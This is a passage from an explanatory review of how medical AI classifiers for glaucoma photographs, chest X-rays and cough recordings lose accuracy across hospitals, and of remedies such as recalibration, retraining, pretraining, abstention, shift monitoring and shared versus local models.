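The first number raises or lowers every prediction, and the second, b, stretches or compresses the differences between them. Unlike the label-shift correction, this adjustment doesn't assume that only prevalence has changed. But as long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUC doesn't change.

Glaucoma detection from eye photographs shows the effect of that limit. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five standard image networks on each of three small public collections. The average AUC was 0.913 on new images from the same collection and 0.702 on the other two. The researchers then reset the decision threshold using 10% of the new collection's images (48 to 70 images). Specificity rose from about 51% to 67%, but sensitivity fell from about 73% to 61%,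 so balanced accuracy, the average of the two, rose only from 61.6% to 63.9%.

A better threshold could hardly have improved the result. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.702 limits balanced accuracy to about 65% at any threshold.

Changing the training helped somewhat more. Rahman and colleagues raised the AUC to about 0.755 either by varying the colours of the training images more strongly or by shifting every image's colours towards a common reference. Each method closed about a quarter of the gap. Pooling two collections for training did not help, and the AUC on the third was 0.695.

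Retraining on local patients can change the ranking itself. The 0.913 is a rough guide to the possible gain, since those networks had trained on only 340 to 490 images from the collection they were tested on. Some of that gain may come from cues peculiar to each collection, and a gain isn't guaranteed. On a fourth collection, G1020, every network scored about 0.50, and even those trained on it did little better than chance. The limit there is missing information or labels that don't match the images, and further training on the same data won't remove it.

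Updating a model with data from new patients can also make it worse at cases it used to handle, such as rare diseases, a problem Guan and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by leaving important parts of the network unchanged. They should also test the updated model on both old and new patients.

### Large pretrained models

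Medical recordings and images labelled with a diagnosis are scarce, but developers can use the plentiful unlabelled ones to train a network through self-supervised learning. One common method makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to produce similar numerical summaries for the two copies and different summaries for different images. Developers can then train a small classifier on these summaries, using far fewer diagnosed patients than they would otherwise need.

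*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tested self-supervised pretraining on pneumonia X-rays from three sources. Pretraining on two sources raised the AUC on the third by about 0.095, a substantial gain. However, two of the sources, NIH and RSNA, are not separate hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues describe the RSNA collection as a subset of the NIH films that radiologists relabelled. When RSNA was the held-out source, pretraining may therefore have included some of the test films.

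The same paper also reports an attempt to remove information about the hospital from the summaries. This made the hospital harder to identify but did not reliably improve the detection of pneumonia.

*Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (2025) reports that a large model for heart MRI worked well, without retraining, on 321 people from centres outside its training data. But the model reconstructs a clear image from an incomplete scan, which is easier to transfer to new centres than diagnosis because the correct image doesn't depend on how common a disease is or how local doctors define it.

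There is less reason for optimism about sound. As Zhang and colleagues found with tuberculosis coughs, the summaries that pretrained models produce contain information about the microphone and the room as well as the patient, so a classifier built on them can still learn to rely on recording conditions instead of signs of disease.

### Declining to answer

A model can abstain when an input is too unlike its training data. For example, the software might compare a numerical summary of a new recording with those of the training recordings and give no result if even the closest ones differ too much. Checking the model's own confidence is not enough, because a single unreadable image can produce a confident wrong answer, as Guan and colleagues warn.

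Suppose a model is right for 85% of familiar recordings and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and 30 of a clinic's 100 children have unfamiliar recordings. If it answers for everyone, it is right 77.5% of the time. If it abstains on those 30, it is right for 85% of the other 70, and a doctor has to assess the 30 without it.

Letting a model abstain, or decline to give a result, helps when a photograph is dark, a microphone is unusual or a recording contains a second cough. It does little for a child with mild pneumonia whose cough sounds like a cold, because the training data contain many similar coughs and the recording won't stand out as unusual. And if most of a clinic's patients differ from those in the training data, the model will abstain too often to be of much use there.

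### Identifying the shift before correcting it

Monitoring compares recent patients with those on whom the developers validated the model. Software can do this without knowing the recent patients' diagnoses, by comparing either the model's outputs or its inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. Comparing outputs worked best for detecting a change in prevalence. But with 250 mammogram examinations, comparing outputs detected a change of scanner only 25% of the time, while comparing inputs, using image summaries from pretrained networks, detected it at least 80% of the time.

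Choosing the right correction requires knowing what changed, not only that something did. Suppose a new scanner makes films brighter, and the model's average probability of pneumonia rises from 10% to 20%. A hospital that mistook this for an outbreak would apply the label-shift correction and multiply every patient's odds by 2.25. If the scanner had already inflated a patient's probability to 50%, the correction would raise it to 69%. The right response is to adjust the images or retrain the model on films from the new scanner. Adjusting the images would not help in a real outbreak.

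With up to 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, the method of Roschewitz and colleagues usually correctly identified a change in prevalence or in the images more than 80% of the time. When both had changed, as they probably would if a hospital model were moved to a clinic, it was correct 85% of the time on average with 1,000 new images. For most of the datasets, it raised a false alarm in about 5% of checks. At that rate, a hospital that checked every month would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

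The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. It also can't detect a change in the definition of the disease, since the images and the outputs would stay the same. A hospital needs new diagnoses to detect that change. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that uses them. The software trains simple models on data from each hospital or time period and tests them on the others, which shows where the link between findings and diagnosis has changed. It is designed for tables of patient data, so hospitals must first turn images and recordings into numbers.

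A small clinic that sees five coughing children a week would take almost two years to collect 500 recordings, so it would have to pool its data with other clinics.

### One model for everyone or one for each site

Developers can aim for a single model that works everywhere or fit a model to each site. EPFL argues for a single model in the case of DeepBreath, on the grounds that noise, microphones and the way a nurse holds the device have nothing to do with disease, so a model trained on enough varied data should learn to ignore them. A shared model can also learn from rare cases that no single hospital sees often, and researchers can validate it in large studies. The gain from pretraining on several X-ray collections and DeepBreath's steady pneumonia score both support this view, although both results have the weaknesses described above.

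The case for local models is that some differences between sites are real. A cough is more likely to be a sign of tuberculosis where the disease is common, and hospitals define pneumonia differently. A model that ignores such differences will be wrong at some sites. The best evidence is the 0.21 gap in AUC between familiar and unfamiliar eye photographs, and the finding that adding a second hospital's X-rays made the worst result worse in 43% of comparisons.

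Much of this disagreement goes away if developers train one shared model to extract signs of disease from a sound or image, and let each site use its own prevalence estimate, calibration and threshold. This works if the signs of disease are the same everywhere. A site where the signs or the definition of the disease differ needs a model trained on its own diagnoses.

Large hospitals have enough sepsis cases to do that. If 5% of the coughing children at the small clinic have pneumonia, the clinic sees about 13 cases a year. That is far too few to train a model and barely enough to check one, so the clinic has to rely on a shared model developed with data from similar clinics.
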